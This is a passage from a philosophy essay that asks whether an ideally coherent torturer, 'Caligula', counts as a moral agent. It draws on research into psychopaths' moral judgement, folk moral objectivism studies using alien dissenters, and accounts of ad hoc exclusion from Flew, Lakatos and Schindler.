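Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, lists several deficits that philosophers have used to excuse psychopaths, including a lack of moral understanding, of moral rationality, of personhood, and of the capacity for full reactive attitudes such as resentment. Caligula is plainly a person, and nothing in Gibbard's description prevents him from resenting a treacherous general. He is also rational, unless moral rationality requires more than coherence. The remaining possible excuse is a lack of moral understanding, which raises the old question of whether someone understands a moral reason if he does not treat it as one.

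Watson's view is the best support for the exclusion. It explains why infants, dogs and psychopaths are all exempt, and it was not devised to rescue a theory about where reasons come from. But it exempts Caligula only if moral reciprocity requires being able to accept a demand. If reciprocity requires only being able to understand the demand, reply to it and bargain over it, he is accountable.

Talbert's view could help Humean constructivists, who seemed unable to blame Caligula for ignoring reasons he did not have. Talbert's victim can resent a man for treating considerations that matter to her as if they counted for nothing, without claiming that they gave him a reason. She must think that he was not justified, but a Humean can let her judge this from her own standpoint. Street could then blame Caligula while still holding that he lacked those reasons, though his victim would have to give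 up the thought that he ought, by his own standards, to have listened.

### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Philosophers often study psychopaths to find out whether anyone can understand morality without caring about it. Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's 20-item checklist, which covers traits such as superficial charm, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, Hare's threshold for diagnosis is a score of 30.

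James Blair's 1995 study started the modern debate. It used a task from research on children, who by the age of three think it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but wrong to pull someone's hair even with the teacher's permission. Psychologists call rules like the one against talking conventional, and rules like the one against hair-pulling moral. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the participants as patients in psychiatric hospitals and says that the psychopaths struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

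People who saw morality as just another set of regulations should have said that hair-pulling is fine with permission. Surprisingly, Blair's psychopaths tended to err the other way, saying that no violation was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed so that they would be released sooner. Neil Levy notes that the answers fit equally well with the opposite theory, that psychopaths take every rule to be a moral one. With ten people in each group, the study was too small to settle the matter.

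Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a larger study of 109 prisoners in 2012. To remove the incentive to condemn everything, they told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out those acts. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

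Levy argues that the researchers had changed the task. The prisoners had to sort acts as most people would, which requires knowing how others use moral language, and an anthropologist can know that without sharing the local beliefs. The researchers also helped the prisoners by telling them how many acts belonged in each group. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in scores, and that prisoners with more of the emotional deficits did worse. He predicts that psychopaths would deny that some of these rules bind them if they were asked suitable questions and had nothing to gain by looking good, which would make them more like Caligula.

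Other researchers used moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. The groups gave similar judgements, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. But a group of 14 is too small to rule out a modest difference. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues asked people both what they judged acceptable and what they would do, and found that psychopathic traits affected only what people said they would do (*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 2013).

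Later work has made simple claims about psychopathy and moral judgement harder to defend. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that the two were related, but with correlations below 0.2, so psychopathy accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in moral judgement. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study of offenders, found no meaningful relation between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, although the separate components of psychopathy were related to those decisions in different directions. Two people with the same total score can therefore respond very differently to a moral question.

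*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 research review, treats the central question as still in dispute. Some researchers think that people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society considers wrong, while others think they understand it perfectly well but have different standards. The review describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that both explanations are partly right. The participants were not convicted psychopaths, but the study asked separately about personal and societal standards, which earlier tasks had not distinguished.

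Sinnott-Armstrong has since moved closer to the view that psychopaths lack something important. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments that measured prisoners' automatic responses to words. Words such as "murder" triggered a negative response in under a second in prisoners low in psychopathy. This response was weak or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they responded normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. He infers that they can state moral rules without appreciating them, and that this is a legal ground for an insanity defence. The results are hard to fake, which is useful when testing people who lie a lot. But a missing reaction is weak evidence of a missing ability. A homicide detective may no longer flinch at the word "murder" but still appreciate what is wrong with it.

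These experiments can show whether the kind of person Watson and Talbert are arguing about exists and how common he is, but not whether blindness to moral reasons excuses anyone. Psychopaths are such people if they understand morality and don't care about it. If they misunderstand it, some of them have an ordinary excuse that both sides could accept.

### Poor planners

Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom have each argued that psychopaths are bad at practical reasoning in general. Philosophers had presented psychopaths as clear-headed people who lack only moral concern, and so as proof that reason does not lead to morality. If psychopaths also fail to pursue their own interests sensibly, they are much weaker evidence for that claim.

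A good deal of evidence suggests that many do fail. Levy mentions a prisoner who told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these. Psychopaths are often impulsive and tend to have no plans for reaching their goals. Finlay adds that they feel less fear than other people and take little care of their own future. He suspects that their neglect of other people and of their own future has a common cause, since caring about others and about oneself in ten years both require imagining how somebody will feel in circumstances that are not present.

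*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, a 2015 study of people outside prison, fits this suggestion. Psychopathic traits were more closely tied to judgements about frightening people than to judgements about injuring them, and the link was partly explained by how people thought they would feel if they heard a frightening remark. Levy quotes a rapist who could not see why his victims' fear was so terrible, since he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant. A man like that is making a factual mistake about what his victims went through.

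Caligula makes neither sort of mistake, so real psychopaths are a poor guide to his case, and what excuses them may not excuse him. Some psychopaths do plan well, however. Levy points to "snakes in suits", successful psychopaths who seem able to pursue a goal for years and resemble Caligula more than the men in most prison studies do.

The evidence also gives Kantians a little encouragement. If cruelty and bad planning have a common cause, perhaps someone who reasoned perfectly would not be cruel. But a cause found in human brains need not be present in every possible agent.

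### Restraint without resentment

In "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson contrasted the reactive attitudes with the objective attitude, which is to see someone as a person to be managed, treated, trained or cured. One can fear, pity, fight or negotiate with such a person, but one can't resent or forgive him, quarrel with him, or really reason with him. People also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, as when a nurse stops arguing with an abusive drunk and keeps him away from the other patients.

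If Caligula is not a moral agent, the objective attitude is always the appropriate one to take towards him, at least as far as morality is concerned. His guards may lock him up and offer him better food for good behaviour. A victim may dread him for the rest of her life, but she would be mistaken to wait for an apology.

Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and send them to secure institutions that concentrate on managing and treating them. He cites a programme developed by Michael Caldwell that has shown some promise in reducing the harm psychopaths do, though it does not cure them.

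Detaining someone because he is dangerous removes some protections that punishment offers, though it may sound gentler than prison. A burglar with a three-year sentence goes home after three years, because his punishment has to fit what he did. The state may hold a dangerous person for as long as the danger lasts, which in Caligula's case is probably for life. If danger is the only test, the state might also detain him before he has hurt anyone. It might even try to change his values without his consent, and nothing in a coherent Caligula's standpoint would lead him to agree.

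The exclusion can be partial. Ramplin and Ayob, in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, contrast the view that psychopaths cannot function as moral agents at all with the view that their impairments only reduce their responsibility. In his doctoral thesis, Baxter (2017) argues that psychopaths are not responsible for ignoring the kinds of reasons they cannot respond to. If Caligula responds to reasons of fairness, his guards could resent him for cheating at cards while treating his cruelty only as something to manage, a mix of attitudes that parents also take toward small children.

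Whichever version is right, Caligula remains a moral patient, because he can suffer and cares about what happens to him. His guards may restrain him as far as the safety of others requires, much as a hospital may isolate someone with a dangerous infection, but they owe him food, medicine and decent treatment. They may not torture him for revenge, and if he is not a moral agent, they could not claim that he deserved it.

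## What ordinary people think about extreme moral disagreement

Realists count it in their favour that most people would call Caligula mistaken, while Hopster suggests that people may not regard him as a moral agent. Both claims are about ordinary opinion, and psychologists and philosophers have run several dozen studies of whether people think morality is objective. None of the main studies used an ideally coherent torturer like Caligula, but some used aliens who have much in common with him.

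### Disagreements between similar people

Researchers usually describe two people who disagree about a moral claim and ask participants whether one of the two must be wrong. They count participants who say yes as objectivists about that claim. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) describes an early study by Shaun Nichols in which John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it is not. About 78 per cent of participants said that one of them was right and the other wrong, rather than that there was no fact of the matter. When Wainryb and colleagues asked 5-, 7- and 9-year-olds about hitting and kicking, an even larger share, nearly all, said that only one side could be right.

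In the first experiment of *The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008), 50 Princeton students read 26 statements and said whether each was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then told the students that an earlier participant had disagreed with them about some of the statements they felt strongly about. The students said, for example, whether that person was surely mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. Instead of asking whether each statement was an opinion, a second experiment with 76 people asked whether it could have a correct answer. Goodwin and Darley combined each person's two answers about a statement into a score from 1 (least objectivist) to 3 (most objectivist).

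| | Facts | Ethics | Social conventions | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.91 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Second experiment | 2.70 | 2.60 | 1.97 | 1.43 |

Participants treated moral claims much more like facts than like tastes, but they did not treat all moral claims alike. In the second experiment, 83 per cent thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad. Only 17 per cent thought so about assisted death, although participants on average agreed with both statements.

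In 2013, Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues let participants decide which statements were moral, and found the same unevenness. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reports that objectivity ratings for the statements most participants classed as moral ranged from 5 to 85 per cent. Hopster puts the figure at 15 per cent for first-trimester abortion and 60 to 85 per cent for the bank robbery. Torture for fun would probably rate about as high as the robbery. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley later found people to be more objectivist about statements that condemn wrongdoing, and about statements they think most people accept.

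In Goodwin and Darley's experiments, however, the person who disagreed was another participant, presumably from much the same background. Pölzler and Wright point out that a cultural relativist, who thinks an act is wrong if one's culture mostly regards it as wrong, would also say that when two people from the same culture disagree, one of them must be mistaken. These results are therefore weak evidence of what people think about someone with radically different values.

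### Horace, the Mamilons and the Pentars

Sarkissian and colleagues varied who disagreed with whom. They told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks these acts are wrong, and someone else thinks they are permissible. For some students, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was one of the Mamilons, an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, or one of the Pentars, a race of extraterrestrials. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two who disagreed must be wrong.

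In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with the original materials and reprinted the description of the Pentars. Pentars feel no love, friendship, pleasure or pain. Their only purpose is to reshape every object they can find into a perfect pentagon. They are extraordinarily rational and efficient in working together, and can always count on each other's help. But if killing other Pentars would best serve the project, they kill them at once and make pentagons out of the bodies.

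The table gives the average agreement that at least one of the two must be wrong.

| Participants | Sam | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 New York students, each asked about one dissenter | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 61 students in Charleston, each asked about all three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 615 American adults (Sousa and colleagues) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

People were less inclined to insist that somebody was wrong when the dissenter was stranger. The Charleston students showed this pattern even when they could compare all three cases, so they apparently did not consider it a mistake. A group of 151 students in Singapore showed it too, though more weakly, and Pölzler and Wright report a successful replication with children. The average answers were less consistent across groups than the pattern was. Relative to the scale's midpoint of 4, the New York students leaned towards saying that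 the Pentar and the classmate could both be right, while the American adults leaned very slightly the other way.

The participants were less relativist about historical facts than about morality. Sarkissian and colleagues asked 88 students at Duke University about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. Average agreement that one of them must be wrong was 5.5 when they disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, but 3.3 when they disagreed about moral offences, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday.

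These results seem to favour Humean constructivists, but they suggest a different kind of relativism from Street's. In another experiment, with 118 students, the researchers also varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian. Their nationality made no overall difference, but who was judging them still mattered a great deal. Street's theory implies the opposite, because it holds that Horace's reasons do not depend on who is judging him. The participants' answers fit better with the theory Barros recommends, in which the standard for a moral claim varies with the speaker.

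Joshua Knobe, who worked on the Pentar study, and Justin Khoo later studied whether people think such speakers really disagree. They found that in some cases people tend to say two speakers disagree about a moral question but deny that at least one must be incorrect. This helps relativists answer the objection that nobody can disagree with Caligula if he is right by his own standards.

### Whether the aliens understood

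A Pentar feels no pain and may not know what is bad about being stabbed. Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants were taking this into account, so they asked the 615 adults what they had assumed. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the dissenter understood the victims' aversion to being harmed was 5.7 for Sam and 3.4 for the Pentar. If a Pentar thinks that stabbing is no worse than a tap on the shoulder, it is not really judging the same act as the classmate. Participants who assumed more understanding gave more objectivist answers. But the difference between Sam and the Pentar remained after the researchers accounted for assumed understanding, so it may not be the whole explanation.

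The scenarios in a new experiment with 244 people specified that the child was healthy and that the passer-by was innocent and stabbed against their will. Participants could also answer that only the critic of the act was right, that both sides were right, or that there was no truth of the matter. The share who said that only the critic was right was 82 per cent for an American dissenter, 74 per cent for a Mamilon and 53 per cent for an alien called Velvet.

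They then gave 238 people different descriptions of Velvet, who in every version thinks that the stabbing was not wrong.

| Description of Velvet | Only the critic is right | Both are right | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has human feelings and understands that people hate being stabbed because it hurts | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Lacks those feelings but understands | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Lacks both the feelings and the understanding | 48% | 34% | 18% |

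The first Velvet resembles Caligula more than the Pentars do, because Caligula enjoys himself, feels pain and knows why his victims hate being hurt. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought that only Velvet's critic was right, which favors realism. But the description does not say that Velvet is ideally coherent, so some participants may have assumed that an alien with human feelings would agree with the critic after more thought.

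Velvet and the Pentars also comment only on what a human has done. Nobody asked the participants whether a Pentar who killed a child would be doing wrong, so the Pentar results give Hopster's suggestion little support.

Sousa and colleagues came closer to this question in their last experiment, with 254 people, in which a Mamilon called Baako commits the act himself. In one version he suffocates his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive, and his people see nothing wrong with it. An outsider says this is wrong whatever the cultural norms, and 92 per cent of participants agreed. Only 37 per cent agreed when the child had a deadly, contagious disease and was unlikely to survive. So most people do not think that Baako's culture exempts him from the requirement not to kill a healthy child. Street could agree with them, since a human father probably has many values of his own that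 count against killing his child.

### Whether the questions measure objectivity

Pölzler and Wright doubt that many of these studies measured what people think about objectivity. A student who calls a statement about stem cell research "true" may only mean that she agrees with it. People may also use "correct" and "mistaken" without supposing that there are moral facts. Many may have no view about something so abstract and choose whichever answer sounds most sensible.

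Even a clear objectivist answer would not show that someone is a realist. Sousa and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't believe in a separate realm of numbers can still think that anyone who denies that two and two make four is mistaken. Similarly, someone may think it makes no sense to approve of stabbing an innocent person without having a view about what makes the stabbing wrong. A Kantian constructivist would also say that only Velvet's critic is right, and so would Hopster if the critic's judgement followed from every moral agent's standpoint.

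In their own experiments, Pölzler and Wright explained the positions to participants, checked that they understood them, and offered a wider range of answers. Besides realism, participants could choose the view that morality depends on their culture, on the individual or on God's commands, that there are no moral truths, or that moral sentences do not state facts. 87 per cent of answers in the abstract tasks and 92 per cent in the concrete tasks rejected realism. Pölzler and Wright concede that offering so many alternatives may have inflated these figures. If every realist answer had five alternatives, people choosing at random would reject realism 83 per cent of the time.

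These figures are compatible with the large majorities that Sousa and colleagues found. A woman who believes that stabbing is wrong because God forbids it would say that Velvet is mistaken, but Pölzler and Wright would count her as rejecting objectivism. (If they had counted her as an objectivist, the figures would have been 77 and 88 per cent.)

Moss et al. (2025) describe research in which people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and disagree about which are which. Their answers also depend on context, such as how socially distant the dissenter is. If that is right, neither realists nor Humeans can claim that common sense fully supports them.

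### A question that would separate the views

Suppose a participant says that a Pentar who approves of what Horace did is not necessarily wrong. She may be a relativist who thinks that the Pentar's opinion is right by Pentar standards. Or she may think that Pentars are not moral agents, so that a Pentar's opinion about murder, like a wasp's, is neither right nor wrong. One participant in Sousa and colleagues' study seems to have thought something like this, and wrote that Velvet's species did not seem to have a conscience and would be unable to tell right from wrong.

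The opposite answer does not test moral agency any better, since an adult can call a toddler's opinion wrong without holding the toddler responsible. The published questions therefore do not distinguish relativism about reasons from the view that the alien is not a moral agent.

Other evidence is only suggestive. Pölzler and Wright report that, in experiments by Rose and Nichols, a stronger desire to punish a wrongdoer made people more objectivist. If people have less desire to punish beings they do not regard as moral agents, excluding an alien from moral agency might itself lead them to give answers that look relativist. But the wrongdoers in the Pentar studies were human. Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) that people who reject universal moral truths still tend to regard highly atypical positions as mistaken. Such people may be more likely to regard Caligula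 as mistaken than a Pentar, who thinks like other Pentars.

A better experiment would make Caligula the torturer rather than a commentator. Participants would read that he has ordinary feelings, knows what his victims suffer, and would not change his mind however long he reflected. They would also read that he thinks he owes it to his friends to keep his promises, but has just broken one to save himself trouble. The researchers would then ask whether he has any reason to stop torturing people, whether it is fair to blame him for the torture, and whether it is fair to blame him for breaking the promise.

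| What the participant thinks of Caligula | Reason to stop torturing? | Fair to blame him for torture? | Fair to blame him for the broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moral agent in error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A moral agent with reasons of his own | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Not a moral agent | No | No | No |

The question about the promise distinguishes the last two views. Someone who thinks Caligula is a moral agent with unusual reasons can blame him for violating a requirement that follows from his own standpoint. Someone who thinks he is not a moral agent should not blame him for breaking the promise. A participant who thinks he is mistaken but not responsible would answer yes to the first question and no to the other two.

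The researchers would also have to ask participants to describe Caligula in their own words. Anyone who writes that Caligula must be secretly ashamed, or that he would stop if someone explained things to him properly, has imagined someone other than the person the study describes.

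## When excluding an agent is ad hoc

Even if surveys showed that most people do not regard a coherent Caligula as a moral agent, a constructivist could exclude him for a bad reason, namely that counting him would refute the theory. Philosophers call such a move ad hoc. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, starts from the dictionary meaning, "formed, arranged, or done for a particular purpose only". Having a particular purpose is not a fault in itself. For example, a plumber who bends a bracket to fit one awkward pipe has done nothing wrong. An exclusion is ad hoc in the bad sense if it has no independent ground and denies an agent a status only because counting the agent would refute the theory.

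### Scotsmen, fish and whales

Flew (1975), in *Thinking about Thinking*, imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The following Sunday, the same newspaper reports even worse behaviour by a Mr Angus MacSporran in Aberdeen. Instead of admitting his mistake, the man says that no *true* Scot would do it. Nothing can now refute his claim, but it no longer gives any information about Scots. Wikipedia quotes a 1966 version about Scotsmen who put sugar on their porridge, in which Flew complained that the claim had become an "impotent tautology".

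Not every argument of this form is bad. The blog Love of All Wisdom (2014) gives the example of someone who says that all fish breathe through gills, hears that whales breathe through lungs, and answers that whales are not truly fish. That answer is sound because zoologists have other reasons for not classing whales as fish, such as that whales suckle their young and descend from land mammals. Palomar College's *No True Scotsman* says the chauvinist's error is to disallow counterexamples by mere stipulation. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew’s No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, also argues that whether the move is a fallacy depends on context, such as whether the speakers are discussing how to classify something.

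So the claim that Caligula is not truly a moral agent could resemble either remark, depending on whether those who exclude him have a reason comparable to the zoologists'.

### Barring monsters

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the same move in mathematics. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) imagines a class discussing a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the theorem, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

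A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the answer is 4. Another pupil, Delta, refuses to give up the theorem. He says the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it. Alpha produces two pyramids joined along an edge, for which the answer is 3, and Delta changes the definition again. A solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the answer is 0, leads to another definition. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. Alpha sarcastically suggests Delta should save time by defining a polyhedron as anything for which the answer is 2. In a footnote, Lakatos shows that the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had done almost exactly this in earnest when he rejected a star-shaped solid as "not a genuine polyhedron" because the formula did not hold for it.

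A third pupil, Beta, more candidly admits that the odd solids are polyhedra and that the theorem has exceptions, so he restricts it to a class for which he thinks it is true. Street and Harman do much the same when they say that the requirement not to torture does not bind every agent. Hopster's exclusion is closer to Delta's method because it keeps the claim about every moral agent and changes who counts as one.

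Beta's method can exclude too much. To be safe, he finally restricts the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The teacher asks whether this leaves out many polyhedra that obey the formula, and it does. A moral philosopher could make the same mistake by saying that the requirement not to torture binds only people who had affectionate parents. This restriction might exclude Caligula, but it would also exempt many people whose own values forbid torture.

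An exclusion made only to save a claim from a counterexample can still turn out to identify a class worth distinguishing. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that this happened with the polyhedra that obey Euler's formula, because they are the ones that can be moulded into a sphere without tearing or gluing. This description does not mention the corners, edges or faces that the formula counts. If someone found a comparable description of the agents whom morality binds, it would not matter that the search began with a counterexample.

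### Ad hoc hypotheses in science

Karl Popper thought that scientists should distrust an ad hoc hypothesis because they cannot test it independently of the evidence that prompted it. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* describes a problem with this proposal. Physicists once believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but an experiment by Michelson and Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through it. Lorentz and FitzGerald saved the theory by supposing that objects shrink in their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein called this solution highly unsatisfactory, and Popper used it as an example of a hypothesis that nobody could test independently. Popper conceded the point after Adolf Grünbaum showed that the hypothesis did make a further prediction, which another experiment had found to be false.

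Many philosophers instead say that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it has no independent support. Schindler's counterexample is the planet Neptune. Uranus was not following the path Newton's theory predicted, and in 1845 and 1846 Adams and Le Verrier each suggested that an unseen planet was responsible. At that point they had no other evidence for the planet. But Schindler reports no sign that astronomers considered the suggestion ad hoc, even before they found Neptune.

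On his own account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory gave astronomers a reason to expect another planet once they knew how Uranus was moving. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. To account for this, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe assumed that the centres of the small circles on which the two planets moved always stayed on the line between the Earth and the Sun. Nothing else in their theory explained this, and they had no other good reason to believe it.

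Some historians and philosophers think that calling a hypothesis ad hoc only expresses a scientist's taste. Schindler answers that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, scientists could patch up any failing theory and would have no rational way to choose between theories.

His account is about scientific theories, but it applies fairly well to Caligula. Humean constructivism itself gives no reason to deny that Caligula is a moral agent, so excluding him needs support from background views about moral agency, such as those that explain why infants and dogs are exempt. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* offers a definition for both philosophy and science, on which a solution is ad hoc if it has no supporting explanation or does not diagnose the problem. By that standard, someone who excludes Caligula has to explain what makes him exempt.

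An ad hoc claim can still be true. Schindler's example is Max Planck, who was not happy about introducing the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts but did so to fit measurements of radiation. Physicists then worked for decades to find good theoretical reasons for it. If Hopster's exclusion is ad hoc, it could likewise turn out to be correct, but a critic does not have to accept it until someone supplies the reasons.

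### A hundred standpoints

Suppose there are only 100 agents in the world. The judgement that torturing people for fun is wrong follows from the standpoints of 97 of them, while the standpoints of the other three, including Caligula, imply that such torture is fine. The judgement has wide support, but it is not fully objective in Hopster's sense because it does not follow from every moral agent's standpoint.

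A constructivist now excludes the three dissenters because the judgement does not follow from their standpoints. The judgement then holds for every remaining agent, but this method gives the same result for any judgement that has at least one supporter.

| Judgement | Standpoints it follows from | Standpoints struck out | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing people for fun is wrong | 97 | 3 | 97 out of 97 |
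| Everyone should fast on Fridays | 60 | 40 | 60 out of 60 |
| Torturing people for fun is fine | 3 | 97 | 3 out of 3 |
| Everyone should wear yellow | 1 | 99 | 1 out of 1 |

Every judgement in the table is fully objective by this rule, including two that contradict each other. Caligula can exclude the 97 and claim that no moral agent objects to torture. The constructivist may protest that he has excluded almost everyone, but she used the same rule, which does not limit how many agents can be excluded.

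She could add that only minorities may be struck out. This would stop Caligula, but it would also make the judgement about Friday fasting fully objective. And if 97 people enjoyed torture and three opposed it, the three would be struck out. The majority existed before she struck anyone out, so she could have said, truthfully and without excluding anyone, that 97 out of 100 standpoints condemn torture.

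Excluding someone is not always suspicious. If one of the three dissenters were a two-year-old, the constructivist could exclude him because he cannot yet understand what torture is. She would then also have to exclude any two-year-old among the 97, even though she would lose a supporter.

### Four tests for an exclusion

The literature suggests four tests for telling a principled exclusion from an ad hoc one. They come from works on ad hocness and the debate about Caligula, and no single author proposes all four.

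1. **Motive.** The standard must have a motive apart from saving the theory. Someone who had never heard of Caligula should be able to see the point of it.
2. **Statement.** One must be able to state the standard without mentioning the disputed judgement.
3. **Even application.** Whoever proposes the standard must apply it to everyone and accept the results.
4. **Costs.** Whoever proposes it must also accept what it implies about blame and disagreement.

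The first test adapts Schindler's account. It concerns the reasons that support a standard, not its author's motives, since Adams and Le Verrier also wanted to explain away an observation that didn't fit their theory. The second test rules out Alpha's joke definition of a polyhedron and the rule that excluded the three dissenters.

Four characters are useful for the third test: an egoist, a slaveholder from the past whose principles did not count against slavery even on full reflection, an altruist so extreme that he would die giving both his kidneys to strangers, and Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. A good standard does not have to give any particular verdict on them, but its author cannot quietly drop it when the verdict is inconvenient. Lakatos mentions a mathematician, de Jonquières, who devised a definition to exclude the picture frame and may not have noticed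 that it also excluded some solids that obeyed the formula.

Hopster's paper shows why the fourth test is needed. Hopster suggests that people may genuinely disagree with Caligula about what Caligula has moral reason to do, without thinking he is mistaken. A constructivist who excludes Caligula may have to give up both this description of the conflict and the right to blame him.

### How the proposed grounds fare

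Hopster's own ground for excluding the most extreme eccentrics is that they make very bizarre judgements. We can state this without mentioning torture, for instance by calling a judgement bizarre if fewer than one person in 10,000 shares it. But infants and dogs are not exempted for having unusual opinions, and it is hard to see a reason to want this standard except to exclude people like Caligula. Applied consistently, it also excludes the extreme altruist and Parfit's man, who may be a considerate neighbour and pay his debts. It counts the slaveholder as a moral agent as long as slavery is common, but might exclude the first person in his society to condemn it.

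Remoteness from human life is no better a reason to exclude an agent, as the example of the polite alien in the barley field showed. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith holds that morality covers every possible rational agent who can understand how its conduct affects other rational agents, including extraterrestrials. A shark falls outside morality because it cannot understand that it is harming a swimmer. Smith allows that an alien's nature can affect what others are morally required to do. If fists cannot damage its body, there may be no rule against punching it. This changes what counts as harm, but the alien is still subject to the rules. Remoteness also fails to exclude a Caligula who grew up in an ordinary human family.

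Harman restricts certain moral judgements to people whom the relevant considerations could motivate. This restriction has an independent rationale, since people often tell someone what he ought to do in order to guide him, and guidance that cannot move him has little point. Harman states the restriction in general terms, applies it to slaveholders and professional killers, and accepts that it limits how he can criticise them. The restriction passes all four tests, but Caligula still counts as a moral agent under it, so it does not protect the claim that the requirement binds every moral agent.

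A standard based on responsiveness to moral reasons is also independently motivated, since it explains why people do not hold toddlers responsible, but it is hard to state. If a moral agent must respond to the reason against torture, the standard includes the disputed judgement and fails the second test. If he need only respond to some moral reasons, a Caligula who keeps his promises because he owes it to people is still a moral agent. Even this weaker version excludes the egoist, although many people would want to blame an egoist who cheated them.

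Smith thinks that a young child who understands that she is hurting someone may be subject to the rule against it, even if she cannot yet understand that hurting people is wrong. Her inability excuses her but does not exempt her from the rule. If he is right, Caligula's inability to respond to a moral reason might show only that nobody should blame him. The requirement could still apply to him, which a Humean who excludes him wants to deny.

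Constitutive norms, which supposedly come from agency itself, have a clear motive. They also pass the second test if the derivation works, but not if someone simply writes respect for other people into the definition of an agent. Smith's lecture offers a derivation based on robustness, the requirement that an ideal agent's ability to learn about the world and satisfy his desires should not depend on luck. An agent living among people who might interfere with him is safer if they strongly desire to help him and leave him alone. As with Smith's earlier argument, it takes a further step to show that he must want the same for them, and an agent who falls short of the ideal is still open to criticism. All four test characters probably fall short of it too.

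Excluding agents with unintelligible values easily passes the tests, because an interpreter must be able to tell what an agent is doing before she can judge it. But this criterion may exclude Parfit's man, and it does not exclude Caligula, whose enjoyment of torture is easy to understand.

The last ground for exclusion is an incapacity for mutual recognition, which Watson uses to exempt psychopaths. There is an independent reason for this criterion, and Watson accepts its unwelcome consequences. Whom it excludes depends on its wording. A slaveholder recognises his neighbours but not the people he enslaves. If recognising some people is enough, he is a moral agent, and so is a Caligula who deals honestly with his generals. If a moral agent must recognise everyone, both are excluded, and we cannot hold slaveholders accountable for slavery.

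| Ground | Independent motive? | Statable without the disputed judgement? | Result of applying it evenly | Costs accepted? | Does it exclude Caligula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bizarre judgements | Weak | Yes, if rarity decides | Also excludes the altruist and Parfit's man | Not fully by Hopster | Yes |
| Remoteness from human life | Weak | Yes | Excludes kind aliens and keeps human slaveholders | Not fully by Hopster | Not if he is an ordinary human being |
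| Motives out of reach | Yes | Yes | Exempts the egoist and some slaveholders | Yes, by Harman | Only from particular requirements |
| No responsiveness to moral reasons | Yes | Yes, if it covers moral reasons in general | Also excludes the egoist | Yes, by Watson | Only if he responds to none |
| Constitutive norms | Yes | Only if the derivation works | All four characters may fall short | Few, since criticism is still possible | No, unless bad agents are not agents |
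| Unintelligible values | Yes | Yes | May exclude Parfit's man | Few | No |
| No mutual recognition | Yes | Yes | Keeps the slaveholder if recognising some people is enough | Yes, by Watson | Only if he recognises nobody |

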